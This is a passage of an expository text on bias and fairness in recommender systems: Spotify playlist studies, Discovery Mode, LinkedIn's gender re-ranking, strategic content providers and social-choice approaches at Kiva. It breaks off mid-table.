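*Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021) tested both complaints on New Music Friday, a weekly list that Spotify's editors compile by hand for each country. It compared the editors' rankings with how the songs did afterwards. Editors generally rank a song higher if they expect people to play it more. If they apply the same standard to everyone, songs in fifth place should do equally well whichever label released them. If independent songs in fifth place regularly get fewer plays than major-label songs there, the editors must have held the independents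 to a lower standard. Economists have used this outcome test to look for bias in hiring, policing and bail decisions.

The data covered 5,736 songs in the top twenty of Spotify's lists for 26 countries in 2017. At the same position, independent songs got fewer plays than major-label songs, and songs by women got fewer than songs by men. Spotify's editors were therefore favouring the groups they supposedly neglected, ranking their songs higher than plays alone would justify. The boost was about two places for independent songs and about 1.4 for songs by women, though the difference for women appeared only below the top ten.

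Aguiar and colleagues also estimated how heavily the editors seemed to weight each play. Plays of independent songs counted at least 40% more than plays of major-label songs, and plays of songs by women about 10% more than plays of songs by men. With 40% extra weight, an independent song that editors expect to get 80,000 plays scores 112,000 and ranks above a major-label song expected to get 100,000.

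They then compared the positions of songs with similar visible characteristics, such as tempo, key and the artist's past success, as researchers have done with products on Amazon. This gave the opposite result for independent labels, a *disadvantage* of about one place, probably because major-label songs have more of the appealing qualities that the listed characteristics miss. The Amazon comparisons could be wrong for the same reason, in either direction.

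A weakness of the outcome test is that major-label songs might do better afterwards because their labels advertise more. The result held when the researchers looked only at plays in the first week, and when they allowed for places on other Spotify playlists, but they couldn't fully rule out promotion elsewhere. The test also covers only one playlist, which is the same for everyone in a country. A personalised playlist could have a different bias or none.

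*Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024), a later study that covers far more of Spotify, followed 519,810 new songs from 2017 to 2020. Independent music's share of playlist promotion rose from 38% to 55%, with places on playlists that have more followers counting for more. One cause was that the number of places on new-music playlists roughly doubled, so Spotify could try out more unfamiliar songs, some of which became hits. But Spotify's playlists also promoted independent songs more than their later plays justified, at least by comparison with playlists that the major labels run.

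Spotify has a financial motive to favour independent music. Royalties are its main cost, and people in the industry generally believe that it pays less for independent music, although the contracts are secret. Universal's chief executive has complained that listeners are guided to music that "is less expensive for the platform to license". Favouring independents could also give Spotify more bargaining power with the major labels.

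The study also found the same tilt in playlists run by people outside both Spotify and the major labels. Those people don't pay Spotify's royalties, which makes cost a less convincing explanation. Perhaps they share the editors' taste for independent music, or perhaps the major labels favour their own songs, which makes everyone else's playlists look biased toward independents by comparison.

Playlist choices matter to artists, whatever the motive behind them. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that each additional thousand playlist followers brings a song 6.6 more plays a day. In early 2020, the playlists they studied accounted for 16% of plays among the top 200 songs, up from 12% in 2017.

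### Discovery Mode

Spotify's Discovery Mode, announced in 2020, involves payment more directly. Artists and labels pay nothing up front to mark a song as a priority. According to *What is Spotify's Discovery Mode?*, a help page from the music distributor LANDR, Spotify instead takes 30% of the recording royalties from the resulting streams and doesn't guarantee that it will recommend the song.

According to Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts*, the feature operates in Radio, Autoplay and several kinds of personalised mix. In most of these, Spotify chooses the next song and the listener lets it play. Spotify takes no commission on streams elsewhere.

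An artist who gives up 30% needs about 43% more streams in these places to earn the same amount (1/0.7 = 1.43), unless the new listeners also play the song elsewhere. The result also depends on who else joins. If two similar songs split 2,000 recommended streams equally and only one artist joins, raising her song's share to 1,500, she earns as much as 1,050 streams would bring at the full royalty, while the other artist is left with 500. If both join, the boosts cancel out and each song gets 1,000 streams again, but each artist earns only as much as 700 would bring at the full royalty. The second artist still does better by joining, because 700 is more than 500.

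The US House Judiciary Committee (2021) raised this possibility in a letter to Spotify's chief executive, warning of a "race to the bottom" in royalties. The example assumes a fixed total number of recommended streams. If the feature leads people to listen more, artists as a group lose less.

Few listeners will notice the boost if it only decides between two songs with nearly equal scores. A larger boost could fill a station with songs the listener likes noticeably less, and she would find it hard to tell whether that was happening.

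In November 2025, a listener named Genevieve Capolongo sued Spotify in New York over what she called "modern payola", after the old practice of paying radio stations to play records. She said she preferred music outside the mainstream but kept getting Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber in recommendations that Spotify described as personalised. She wanted the court to make Spotify disclose when payment influences a recommendation, and hoped to represent other users too.

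On April 30, 2026, Judge John Koeltl sent the dispute to private arbitration because Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms of use. He permanently dismissed the class claims and put the case on hold until the arbitration ends, Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* reports. The ruling was about where the dispute should be heard, so it didn't settle whether Discovery Mode misleads listeners or how much it changes their playlists. The law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow also gathered users with similar complaints but has since stopped accepting new clients (*Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?*, 2026).

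### Why outsiders can seldom tell relevance from payment

Burke and colleagues found Spotify's admission, at the bottom of a page, that "commercial considerations" may influence its recommendations. The admission also covers "whether we can monetize" the content. A listener who reads it still can't tell whether money affected the choice of the song now playing.

Researchers have more data than she does, but they also cannot tell from a product's position alone why it was ranked there. Labels on sponsored products reveal only some of the causes. Researchers usually try to solve this by comparing products with similar prices, reviews and delivery, but the Spotify study shows that this method can fail badly.

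Products that ranked highly in the past attract more buyers and so more reviews, through the feedback loop described earlier. A researcher who controls for the number of reviews treats the result of past favouritism as a sign of quality, and will underestimate the bias. Farronato and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that Amazon may also ask for reviews of its own brands more often.

The outcome test avoids some of these problems, but it requires knowing how good the platform expected each item to be and how the item then performed. Both are available for New Music Friday, because anyone can see the editors' order and Spotify publishes daily plays for the top 200 songs in each country. Platforms rarely publish sales figures, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test on a shop or a hotel site.

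The Amazon experiment hid products at random, which moved others up the page for reasons unrelated to their quality. This let the researchers separate the effect of position from that of quality. They found that about half of the link between a high position and a product's value to shoppers reflected its unobserved quality. But a browser extension changes only what its user sees. It can't change the platform's ranking rule or show how sellers would respond to a different one.

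### Theories of harm

Proving that a ranking is biased doesn't prove that anyone is worse off, so competition lawyers ask for a theory of harm, an account of how a particular practice could damage competition or consumers. Franck and Peitz, who proposed the independent-advice benchmark described earlier, divide the harms from ranking into foreclosure and exploitation. Both harms depend on what they call recommendation power, which a platform has when it controls what users notice and businesses need the platform to reach those users.

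Foreclosure means weakening competitors by cutting off their customers. A shop might rank a rival battery maker so low that the rival no longer limits what the shop can charge for its own batteries. A platform can also protect its position as the gateway to customers. Travel platforms do this by demoting hotels that charge less elsewhere, according to a 2020 study by Hunold and colleagues that Aguiar and colleagues cite. A traveller who sees only the ranking may never find out about the cheaper room.

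Exploitation means using the ranking to extract more money from people who already depend on the platform. A platform can do this without promoting any product of its own, by steering users toward offers with high commissions or high prices. It can also make unpaid results less useful so that paid places become more valuable. A seller who drops from third to twelfth in the unpaid results, for example, may have to buy an ad to get her old customers back.

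For this reason Franck and Peitz argue that self-preferencing is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. Amazon could rank its own batteries first without harming shoppers, if shoppers like those batteries. A platform that sells nothing of its own could still do a lot of damage by favouring whoever pays it most.

The evidence so far bears on only some of these harms. The Amazon experiment found almost no immediate effect on shoppers, but foreclosure happens more slowly, as sellers leave or never enter. Franck and Peitz warn that an estimated benefit can even become a loss once prices, entry and other business decisions adjust to the ranking. Discovery Mode fits the theory of exploitation better, since artists pay for exposure they might otherwise have had for free, though showing this would require knowing how much exposure they would get without the feature. Spotify's tilt toward independent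 labels doesn't fit the theory of foreclosure well, because it promotes small suppliers at the expense of large ones and could make the recording industry less concentrated.

### Do satisfied users keep platforms honest?

Platforms reply that they have too much to lose by skewing their rankings. Amazon told the European Commission that it would not risk its reputation by making it hard for customers to find what they want. A good deal of business depends on users trusting recommendations. Pires et al. (2025), in *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, cite older estimates that recommendations generated 35% of Amazon's sales in 2013 and influenced about 80% of what people streamed on Netflix in 2015. If users lost that trust, a platform would also have less influence to sell.

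The studies partly support this reply. Amazon generally ranks cheaper and better-rated products higher. Spotify's editors mostly put the songs most likely to become hits first. More than 80% of the songs in first place on New Music Friday reached a country's daily top 200, compared with about half of those in fifth place and a quarter of those in tenth. About half of that pattern arises because a high position itself brings plays. In both cases the bias modestly adjusts a ranking that otherwise broadly follows what people like.

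But the threat of losing users restrains a platform only if they notice that something is wrong. The internet radio service Pandora tested this for a hearing on royalty rates and found that it could play more or less of any major label's music without a significant negative reaction from listeners. Aguiar and colleagues think that steering on Spotify is even less likely to spoil the experience, because a listener can skip any song or choose another. But skipping only protects her from songs she dislikes, not from a song that is nearly as good as the one she would have heard. Across millions of streams, such small substitutions can save a service money.

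Competition between platforms also works only if users have a better platform to switch to. Switching shops is easy if another one has the same goods and delivers as fast, but it achieves little if the rival takes similar payments or users can't compare the two rankings. Participants in the Amazon experiment didn't go elsewhere when their results changed, but they found good substitutes on Amazon, so this isn't strong evidence that they were trapped.

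The reply is weakest when the harm falls on providers. A shopper hardly notices if one brand of socks replaces another, but the maker of the demoted socks may lose much of its income. Leaving gives the maker no leverage over the platform if its customers stay, so competition for shoppers may do little to protect sellers. Large suppliers are in a stronger position. Spotify can't easily do without Universal's catalogue, which limits how far it can steer listeners away from the major labels.

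### Advertising in AI assistants

AI assistants also recommend hotels and headphones, and they have begun to carry advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States. The company said it would label the ads, show them below the answer and keep them from influencing the answer. Under those terms, an ad is separate from the assistant's recommendation, much as a paid search result is separate from the unpaid results below it.

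If payment did influence an assistant's answer itself, the bias would be harder to detect than on Amazon. An assistant may name only one or two products, so there is no long list in which to measure a gap of four places. It can also favour a product through its wording, for example by praising the sound of some headphones and leaving out the price.

A researcher could test for such influence by asking an assistant the same question many times and changing only which brand is the sponsor. If the assistant recommended a hotel more often when the hotel was a sponsor, the hotel's hidden quality couldn't explain the difference, though it might in a comparison of search positions. The test is easy to run when the researcher writes the model's instructions. On a commercial assistant, only the company can switch sponsorship on and off at random, so outsiders would again need its cooperation.

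## What are creators and sellers owed?

A shop that demotes a company's socks in its rankings wrongs the company only if creators and sellers have some claim to exposure. People who think they do usually appeal to merit, equal opportunity, dependence on the platform or the repair of past disadvantage.

### Grounds for a claim

The argument from merit is that exposure should go to those whose work earns it. A practitioner interviewed for *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) defined fairness as "whether similar items get the same amount of exposure". Researchers often turn this idea into proportional exposure, which allocates exposure in proportion to merit, and *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) gives relevance and catalogue size as examples of how they measure merit. Few musicians would accept either measure. A string quartet can play superbly and still suit only a few listeners,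 so a low relevance score reflects the size of its audience rather than the quality of its work. Proportional exposure rewards the fit between item and user, which is sensible for a recommender but a weak basis for saying that someone deserves to be heard.

Equal opportunity is about the chance to find an audience. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) lists what each party might want from an independent music service, and for artists it includes "the same chance of being recommended, regardless of popularity". This could mean that the service should play a new band and a famous one to 1,000 suitable listeners each who don't know them, then base further recommendations on how those listeners respond. It could also mean that the service should keep giving both bands the same exposure, even after most of those listeners have skipped the new one. The first approach is a fair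 trial and requires only some exploration, while equal exposure is much harder to justify to listeners.

Providers' dependence on a platform matters because many have no other practical way to reach customers. Jaoua, in *Fairness in Social Media Platforms*, argues that recommenders largely determine what professional creators earn, so distributing revenue fairly is as important there as it is in regular jobs. Income also depends on how the platform divides revenue, not only on exposure. According to *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026), streaming services commonly pay artists around 70% of subscription revenue. The "pro-rata" method divides this money by total streams, while the "user-centric" method divides each subscriber's money among the artists that subscriber played.

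Suppose two subscribers each contribute €7, and one plays artist X 90 times while the other plays artist Y 10 times. Under the pro rata method, X gets €12.60 and Y gets €1.40. Under the user-centric method, they get €7 each. The service could therefore multiply Y's income by five by switching methods, without changing anyone's playlist, so an artist's dependence on a platform isn't automatically a reason to change the ranking.

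The comparison with jobs is also limited, because an employer asks for work and owes wages for it, whereas a streaming service accepts songs it never commissioned. Dependence is a good argument against the sudden, unexplained demotion of someone who has built a business on the platform, but a weaker argument for finding every newcomer an audience.

The argument from repair matters most where correcting scores that are too low isn't enough. Fewer women may have had the money and contacts to build a following, so even accurate scores for their songs may be lower than those for men's. Giving their songs more exposure then takes deliberate bias. This is more contested than correcting scores, because the women who gain may not be the ones who lost out, and the men who lose places may have done nothing wrong.

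### Is anyone owed an audience?

The opposing view is that nobody has a right to be listened to. If a musician were entitled to ten minutes of a listener's evening, the listener would have a duty to provide them, and hardly anyone believes that she does. On this view, exposure consists of other people's time, which the platform is supposed to direct on their behalf rather than share out like a stock of goods.

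The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) finds that studies aiming to increase the exposure of obscure items usually don't explain why recommending popular ones is unfair. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) points out a drawback for users: a system that promotes marginalised providers may show users content that doesn't match their stated interests.

However, a creator can have a claim against the platform without having one against listeners. A job applicant has no right to the job, but she can reasonably complain if the employer throws her application away unread. A musician can likewise complain that a service never tried recommending her song, scored it wrongly or moved it down to favour someone who paid. The service could correct any of these problems without obliging anyone to listen to the song.

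The objection is also weak when the listener doesn't mind which song she hears. The platform has to choose between two equally suitable songs somehow, and her right to her own attention gives it no reason to prefer either. The objection is much stronger when an adjustment gives her something she likes clearly less, or overrides a choice she has made. Providers therefore have a stronger claim to fair consideration than to any particular number of listeners.

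A platform's own need to keep its providers is a weaker protection, because it disappears if the platform can easily replace them.

### Where the rules conflict

Each ground suggests a different rule. Suppose four musicians compete for 1,000 equally valuable playlist places. Alan and Dev are men, and Beth and Cara are women.

| Musician | Share of total relevance | Places in proportion to relevance | Equal places | Minimum of 100 | Half to women |
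|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 50% | 500 | 250 | 474 | 455 |
| Beth | 30% | 300 | 250 | 284 | 333 |
| Cara | 15% | 150 | 250 | 142 | 167 |
| Dev | 5% | 50 | 250 | 100 | 45 |

The argument from merit supports the proportional rule, and the stricter reading of equal opportunity supports equal places. The argument from dependence suggests a minimum, which in this example raises Dev to 100 places, with the rest divided according to relevance. The argument from repair suggests group representation, which here means giving each group half the places and dividing each half according to relevance.

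Dev does worst under group representation because men as a group already had more than half of the places. Beth, who was already second, gains the most from it. The service could meet the target by giving Beth all 500 of the women's places and leaving Cara with none. The minimum helps Dev partly at the expense of Cara, who wasn't doing well either. Equal places help Cara and Dev most, but a musician whom few listeners want then gets as much exposure as the one who suits listeners best.

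The right rule may also depend on what exposure is for. *Multi-stakeholder Recommendation and its Connection to Multi-sided Fairness* (Abdollahpouri and Burke, 2019) discusses Kiva, a site where people lend to borrowers who lack access to ordinary credit. Borrowers don't care who sees their request as long as somebody funds it. Once a loan is fully funded, more exposure doesn't help the borrower, whereas each extra stream can bring a musician more income. A guaranteed minimum of exposure therefore suits Kiva better than it suits music.

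### What musicians and other providers say

Interviews give some idea of which rules providers would choose. For *What is fair?*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed seven men and two women who had started their music careers in Spain, Uruguay or Cuba. All nine musicians wanted services to recommend less popular music and to balance male and female artists. Ferraro and colleagues report that the musicians raised the lack of women in answer to a question that didn't mention gender, but one question in the published interview guide gives gender as an example.

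The musicians disagreed about other rules. Three wanted quotas for local music, while five were unsure about quotas but wanted services to promote local music. Two warned that listeners who dislike local music might leave. One suggested a reverse quota, which would require large markets to include music from small ones. Some researchers use catalogue size as a measure of merit. Three musicians thought that artists with more songs should get more recommendations, four disagreed and two were undecided.

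They didn't want services to influence people's taste in musical styles, which seems to conflict with their wish for gender balance. One of the women reconciled the two by arguing that enjoyment depends on things like style rather than the artist's gender, so a service could recommend equal numbers of men and women without trying to change listeners' tastes.

Some complaints were about how music was presented rather than how much exposure it got. One musician objected that an automatic station based on his band also played a band whose ideology he rejected. Two disliked having their oldest hits at the top of their profiles. Shafiloo and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a provider gets enough exposure overall but the system keeps recommending the same few of its items.

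*Amplifying Artists' Voices* (Dinnissen and Bauer, 2023) repeated the study in the Netherlands in early 2022, with 17 artists in 14 interviews. These artists also wanted more diverse recommendations and more control over which of their songs reach which listeners. But they were divided on whether services should intervene to improve gender balance or promote local music, so the first group's unanimity on gender doesn't hold for musicians in general.

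More exposure isn't always welcome. For *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) held four focus groups with six content creators and seven dating app users, who count as providers because the app recommends their profiles. Participants described both overexposure and underexposure as unfair. The researchers cite earlier work which found that LGBTQ+ people can receive hateful messages when an app ignores their matching preferences. A rule that counts every extra view as a benefit would miss this harm. Most participants were white women, and many found it hard to say whether an algorithm treated them fairly because they didn't know how it worked.

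### What users say about fairness adjustments

Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 students at an American university for *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*. The students were aged 18 to 32, and half were studying computing or a related subject. Very few had ever considered whether recommendations were fair to providers, but after a short discussion, many said that it mattered to them.

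The students then considered how Kiva might explain recommendations adjusted to help borrowers whom lenders tend to overlook. Many wanted to know why a region was underfunded and what good their loan could do there. Several wanted to choose between fair and personalised recommendations. One called the adjustment "manipulative in some sort of way" and suggested a short explanation that didn't single out particular borrowers.

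These answers suggest that users object less to helping providers than to being steered without knowing it. But the students were discussing a hypothetical system and never used an adjusted list. People may also support fairness more readily when they are being interviewed about it, and when the system serves a lending charity, than when they are choosing what to listen to.

### LinkedIn's representative rankings

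Recruiters pay to search the professional network LinkedIn for job candidates, and a model ranks the matches by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a re-ranking step built at LinkedIn to make the results representative by gender. A large test on the network measured what users did.

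The target is the gender mix of everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria. If 40% of them are women, then about 40% of the top ten should be women, and so on for the top 25 or 100. The algorithm fills the list from the top:

1. For each position k, a group with target share p should have at least k × p candidates in the first k places, rounded down, and at most k × p, rounded up.
2. If a group would otherwise fall below its minimum, the algorithm takes that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate.
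3. If not, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group still below its maximum.

Suppose the target is 40% women, but every man scores higher than every woman. Sorting by score would put ten men in the top ten. The algorithm puts women in third, fifth, eighth and tenth place, and keeps the women in score order among themselves, and likewise the men. This method always meets the minimums with two or three groups but can fail with four or more, so Geyik and colleagues also provide a more complicated method that always works.

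A 2018 test of the simpler method ran for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom, chosen at random, saw the re-ranked lists. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Skew, the logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share, improved from −0.259 to −0.011 for the worse-off gender in the top 100. If the logarithm is natural, as in the paper's definition, that gender typically went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. If it is base 10, as in the paper's worked example, the rise was from about 55% to about 97%.

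The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all recruiters worldwide.

The number of messages sent is weak evidence that the lists were as good as before, because a recruiter with a job to fill may write to the same number of people even if the list is worse. The number of positive replies is better evidence, since badly matched candidates would probably decline more often. Neither total shows whether recruiters contacted or hired more women.

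The rule also doesn't correct for past disadvantages that kept women from matching the search in the first place. If women make up only 20% of those who match, its target is 20%. Geyik and colleagues relate the rule to equal opportunity because equal shares of the qualified men and women reach the top of the list, but this treats everyone who matches the search as qualified. Someone who trusts the model's scores could object that the rule passes over better candidates, while someone who thinks the scores undervalue women could see it as a correction.

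LinkedIn later distinguished between these two positions. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) sets a default called equal AI treatment, under which a given score should mean the same thing for men and women when the system allocates scarce places. If men with a score of 0.30 go on to make a connection 30% of the time, but women with that score do so 36% of the time, the women's scores are too low.

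In People Also Viewed, which suggests more profiles to someone viewing one, the company found a gap in this direction. Its engineers looked for the cause and tried to close the gap without using members' gender, but eventually decided to use gender to correct the scores. The correction makes the prediction more accurate, so it isn't deliberate bias in the sense used here.

A separate category, "product equity", includes representative re-ranking, prompts telling recruiters that women are underrepresented in a search, and a feature that hides candidates' names and photos. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that engineers lack the context to decide alone how far to favour a group, and that a preference built into a model can have unintended effects as the model changes. They also warn that a correction that makes women more visible could expose them to more harassment.

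They concede that equal treatment can preserve the status quo. If members of a group have rarely used the site, the model may give a highly qualified member of that group a low score, and the error may never be detected. They propose exploration in a small share of sessions, such as 5%. In a hypothetical example of success, a set of recommendations grows from 75 men and 25 women to 75 men and 40 women, so no man loses a place. That can happen when the total grows, but the top of a page has a fixed number of places, so adding one person there displaces another.

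### When providers change what they make

The rules so far treat songs and candidates as fixed, but providers adapt to whatever a ranking rewards. One of the musicians in Ferraro and colleagues' study said that artists now have to build a following on Instagram to be recommended, which has nothing to do with music. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that algorithms can reward frequent posting and push creators to recycle old videos in the hope of repeating a success. Fairness rules could have similar effects, since tying exposure to catalogue size would encourage providers to release more tracks, however similar, and guaranteeing each provider a minimum would encourage them to register twice.

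Even a ranking that always shows people what suits them best can reward providers for offering the wrong item. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives an example with three users and two providers. Each provider wants only to be shown as often as possible. Provider 1 can offer item A or item B, while provider 2 has only item C. The numbers show how much each item would satisfy each user.

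| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (provider 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B (provider 1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C (provider 2) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If provider 1 offers B, only user 3 sees it, and the users' total satisfaction is 2.6. If provider 1 offers A, users 2 and 3 both see it, and the total falls to 2.0. Provider 1 therefore offers A to reach more users, and user 3 gets an item worth 0.2 instead of one worth 0.9, even though the platform judged every user's preferences correctly.

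Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz then ask whether a better rule exists. They want it to be fair in four ways: it never shows a user an item that gives her no satisfaction, it gives equally satisfying items equal chances, it treats each user independently of the others, and it gives the most satisfying item the best chance. They also want stability, meaning providers can reach a point where none would gain by being the only one to switch items. They prove that no rule that always shows an item can guarantee all of this.

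A game like rock-paper-scissors shows the difficulty. Suppose two video makers can each choose comedy, sport or cookery. Each of three viewers loves one topic, likes another somewhat and has no interest in the third. Their tastes differ so that two of the three prefer sport to comedy, two prefer cookery to sport, and two prefer comedy to cookery. If the platform always shows each viewer the best match, whichever video maker is losing can win by switching topics, so they never settle on what to make.

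Their solution is sometimes to show nothing. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain according to what each participant adds. With two providers, if the better item would give a user satisfaction a and the other would give b, the platform shows

- the better item with probability a − b/2,
- the other item with probability b/2,
- neither with probability 1 − a.

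For user 3, who values B at 0.9 and C at 0.1, these probabilities are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. Across all three users, provider 1 can now expect 1.60 showings with B and 0.70 with A, so it offers B. If an empty place counts as zero, the users' expected satisfaction is about 2.1. That is slightly more than the 2.0 they got when provider 1 exploited the best-match rule, but well below the 2.6 they would get if providers didn't act strategically. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that if providers take turns switching to offers that earn them more showings, they will always eventually stop switching under this rule.

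An empty place is easy to accept in the paper's main example, an app that can leave out an advertisement, but a playlist has to play something. The model also assumes that the platform knows exactly how satisfied each user would be, and that providers care only about how often they are shown. The musician who objected to the other bands on his station clearly also cares which bands he appears with.

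*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes later work that tries to maximise engagement while accounting for providers' strategic behaviour, which again raises the question of whether engagement shows what users want. Zhang's model of sellers who set prices in response to a ranking, described earlier, also shows that a ranking rule can't be judged by assuming that providers won't change their behaviour. Real tests therefore need to last long enough for providers to respond. LinkedIn's three-week test gave recruiters time to react to the new lists, but probably didn't give candidates time to respond, for example by rewriting their profiles to match more searches.

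## Who should decide how much each party counts?

Even if creators have a fair claim to be considered, somebody has to decide how much weight to give that claim against what listeners want and what the platform earns. Milano and colleagues argue that designers who try to settle this are in effect doing welfare economics, which judges policies by how well off they leave people. Welfare economists usually assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer, and that their choices reveal their preferences. Recommender researchers make the same assumptions, despite the problems with inferring preferences from clicks.

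When a recommender serves several parties, its designer has to compare benefits measured in different units, such as a listener's enjoyment, a musician's royalties and a company's subscriptions. A system built only for users avoids this because it can apply one measure, such as predicted ratings, to all of them. Milano and colleagues don't think the difficulty of comparison is a reason to go back to serving users alone, since that would only hide the other parties' interests.

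It can also be unclear who the parties are. A shopper who buys disposable plastic is part of the society that has to deal with the waste. If a family shares an account, the "user" the system serves is a blend of several people and may match none of them.

Milano and colleagues leave rights out of this analysis, mainly because benefits are easier to build into software than rights. But a creator whom a platform treats unfairly may still have a legitimate complaint, however much other people gain.

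### Three rules for combining benefits

Suppose a streaming service can choose between three rankings, and somebody has scored how much each party would gain from each ranking compared with having no service.

| Ranking | Listeners | Musicians | Platform | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 8 | 1 | **19** | 1 | 80 |
| Q | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 3 | **144** |
| R | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | **4** | 100 |

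The utilitarian rule, which adds up the scores, favours P. A ranking formula with a weight λ is a version of this rule. The rule assumes that a point represents the same benefit for everyone, so the platform's loss of a point is as bad as a musician's.

A second rule, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, picks the ranking whose worst-off party does best, which is R. It requires comparing how well off the parties are, but not how much each gains or loses. In this example the worst-off party is a company, and few people who favor helping the worst off mean companies. The result also depends on how the parties are grouped. If the musicians' 5 under R is an average of 9 for stars and 1 for newcomers, and all musicians do equally well under Q, then the rule picks Q when newcomers are counted separately.

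The Nash product, which multiplies the scores, is higher for Q than for P. Moving from P to Q triples the platform's gain but cuts the listeners' gain by a fifth and the musicians' by a quarter, so the product grows by a factor of 3 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.8.

If we measure the platform's benefit in units a tenth of the size, its scores become 10, 30 and 40. The rankings haven't changed, but the sum now favours R and the worst-off rule favours P. The product still favours Q, because multiplying one party's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten. The product is therefore unaffected by the choice of units, but it depends heavily on where zero is. If, in the original units, the platform would be 10 points worse off without the service than first assumed, its gains become 11, 13 and 14, and the product favours P, the ranking that the platform likes least. So a party with a poor fallback gets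 less influence. That may seem acceptable for a large company, but a musician who has no other way to reach listeners would also lose influence.

### When the platform decides

In practice, the platform usually decides how much each party counts. In the normal process that Ekstrand and colleagues describe, designers test an idea on stored data, perhaps show it to a few users, and then compare the old and new versions on live traffic. Users influence the result mainly through their behaviour, and only on the measures the designers chose. Burke and colleagues cite research in which practitioners had little freedom to consult the people affected, even when they thought it would be valuable.

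One argument for letting the platform decide is that it pays for the service, knows what the software can do and can correct mistakes quickly. The objection is that the platform is also one of the parties. This objection is weaker for Kiva, the lending site mentioned earlier, because it is a charity that exists to help borrowers. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million of them. Even so, the decision can be difficult for a well-meaning platform, as Kiva shows.

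Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 Kiva employees for *The Many Faces of Fairness* and found four ideas of fairness that sometimes conflict. One is to do the most good overall, much like the sum in the table. Another draws on Rawls and stresses a fair chance for everyone. The others are to follow the same rules consistently and to judge people by their character.

In *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023) turned concerns from the Kiva interviews into software. Each concern gets its own agent, here a set of simple rules. A health agent compares health loans' share of the loans on offer with their share of past recommendations. An Africa agent checks whether recommendation lists include at least one loan to an African country. When a lender arrives, the system chooses which agents take part, then combines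 their preferred lists with the lender's predicted preferences.

The choice of agents affects who bears the burden. In Aird and colleagues' example, the system assigns an agent to lenders whose past loans are mixed. Someone who made five of her ten loans to health projects is a good candidate for the health agent, while someone who made none, or only health loans, is not. Lenders with narrow tastes keep their usual lists, and open-minded lenders, who probably mind the changes least, see most of them.

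*Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023) applied this approach to Kiva data on 4,005 lenders, with one agent for loan size and one for the 16 countries whose loans were funded least often. Lenders who suited one agent mostly suited the other, so the same lenders would tend to get both agents. According to *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026), tests of the design showed that fairness and accuracy conflict, and that voting rules differ in how they balance the two. An engineer who picks a voting rule is therefore also deciding how much fairness counts.

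Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held three workshops with nine Kiva employees for *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026). One participant asked how far Kiva should "play God" by telling lenders what is fair, instead of letting them choose with filters. Another suggested rotating loans like stalls at a farmers' market, so that every borrower gets a turn in the best place. A third said that showing lenders what they already like could get more loans funded, but that "you can't really do that without privileging some loans over others".

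Each workshop settled on three indicators of fairness. The most popular were the rate at which visitors become lenders and the funding rate of loans that are about to expire or nearly funded. Nobody could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others, and one participant proposed starting with some weights and adjusting them by experiment. Some concerns had nothing to do with weights, such as whether it is fair that a large, clear photograph of a smiling face may attract lenders.

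No borrowers or lenders took part in these workshops. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues chose employees because employees will make the decisions and many of them work closely with one of the outside groups. Borrowers would also be hard to represent. Smith and colleagues explain that local partners often pay out a loan before Kiva's lenders have funded it, so a change in the ranking mostly affects later borrowers, whom nobody can identify yet.

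### Letting users choose

A platform could avoid deciding for everyone by letting each user set the balance. One Kiva employee suggested asking lenders when they arrive whether they want to choose for themselves or have Kiva choose for them. Several of the students Sonboli and colleagues interviewed wanted a similar choice.

User controls over ranking work well when the choice mainly affects the user, as when a listener gives up some familiar songs for more variety. They work less well when the choice also affects other parties. A listener who sets the weight on new artists to zero reduces those artists' exposure, and the artists have no say in it. The platform also still sets the default for everyone who never opens the settings.

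A more radical proposal is to separate the ranking from the platform, so that users can pick an algorithm made by someone else. Researchers call this algorithmic pluralism, or middleware. In *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market with data on films, books and video games. All users started with a general recommender. If their satisfaction fell below a threshold, they could switch to a second recommender that showed only items in one niche genre, such as platform games.

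Buhayh and colleagues compared four rules for what happens to a user's history when she switches. The table shows their results relative to having only the general recommender. It covers video games, using the algorithm that produced the largest differences.

| Rule | Old service keeps her history? | New service gets it? | Users with niche tastes | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
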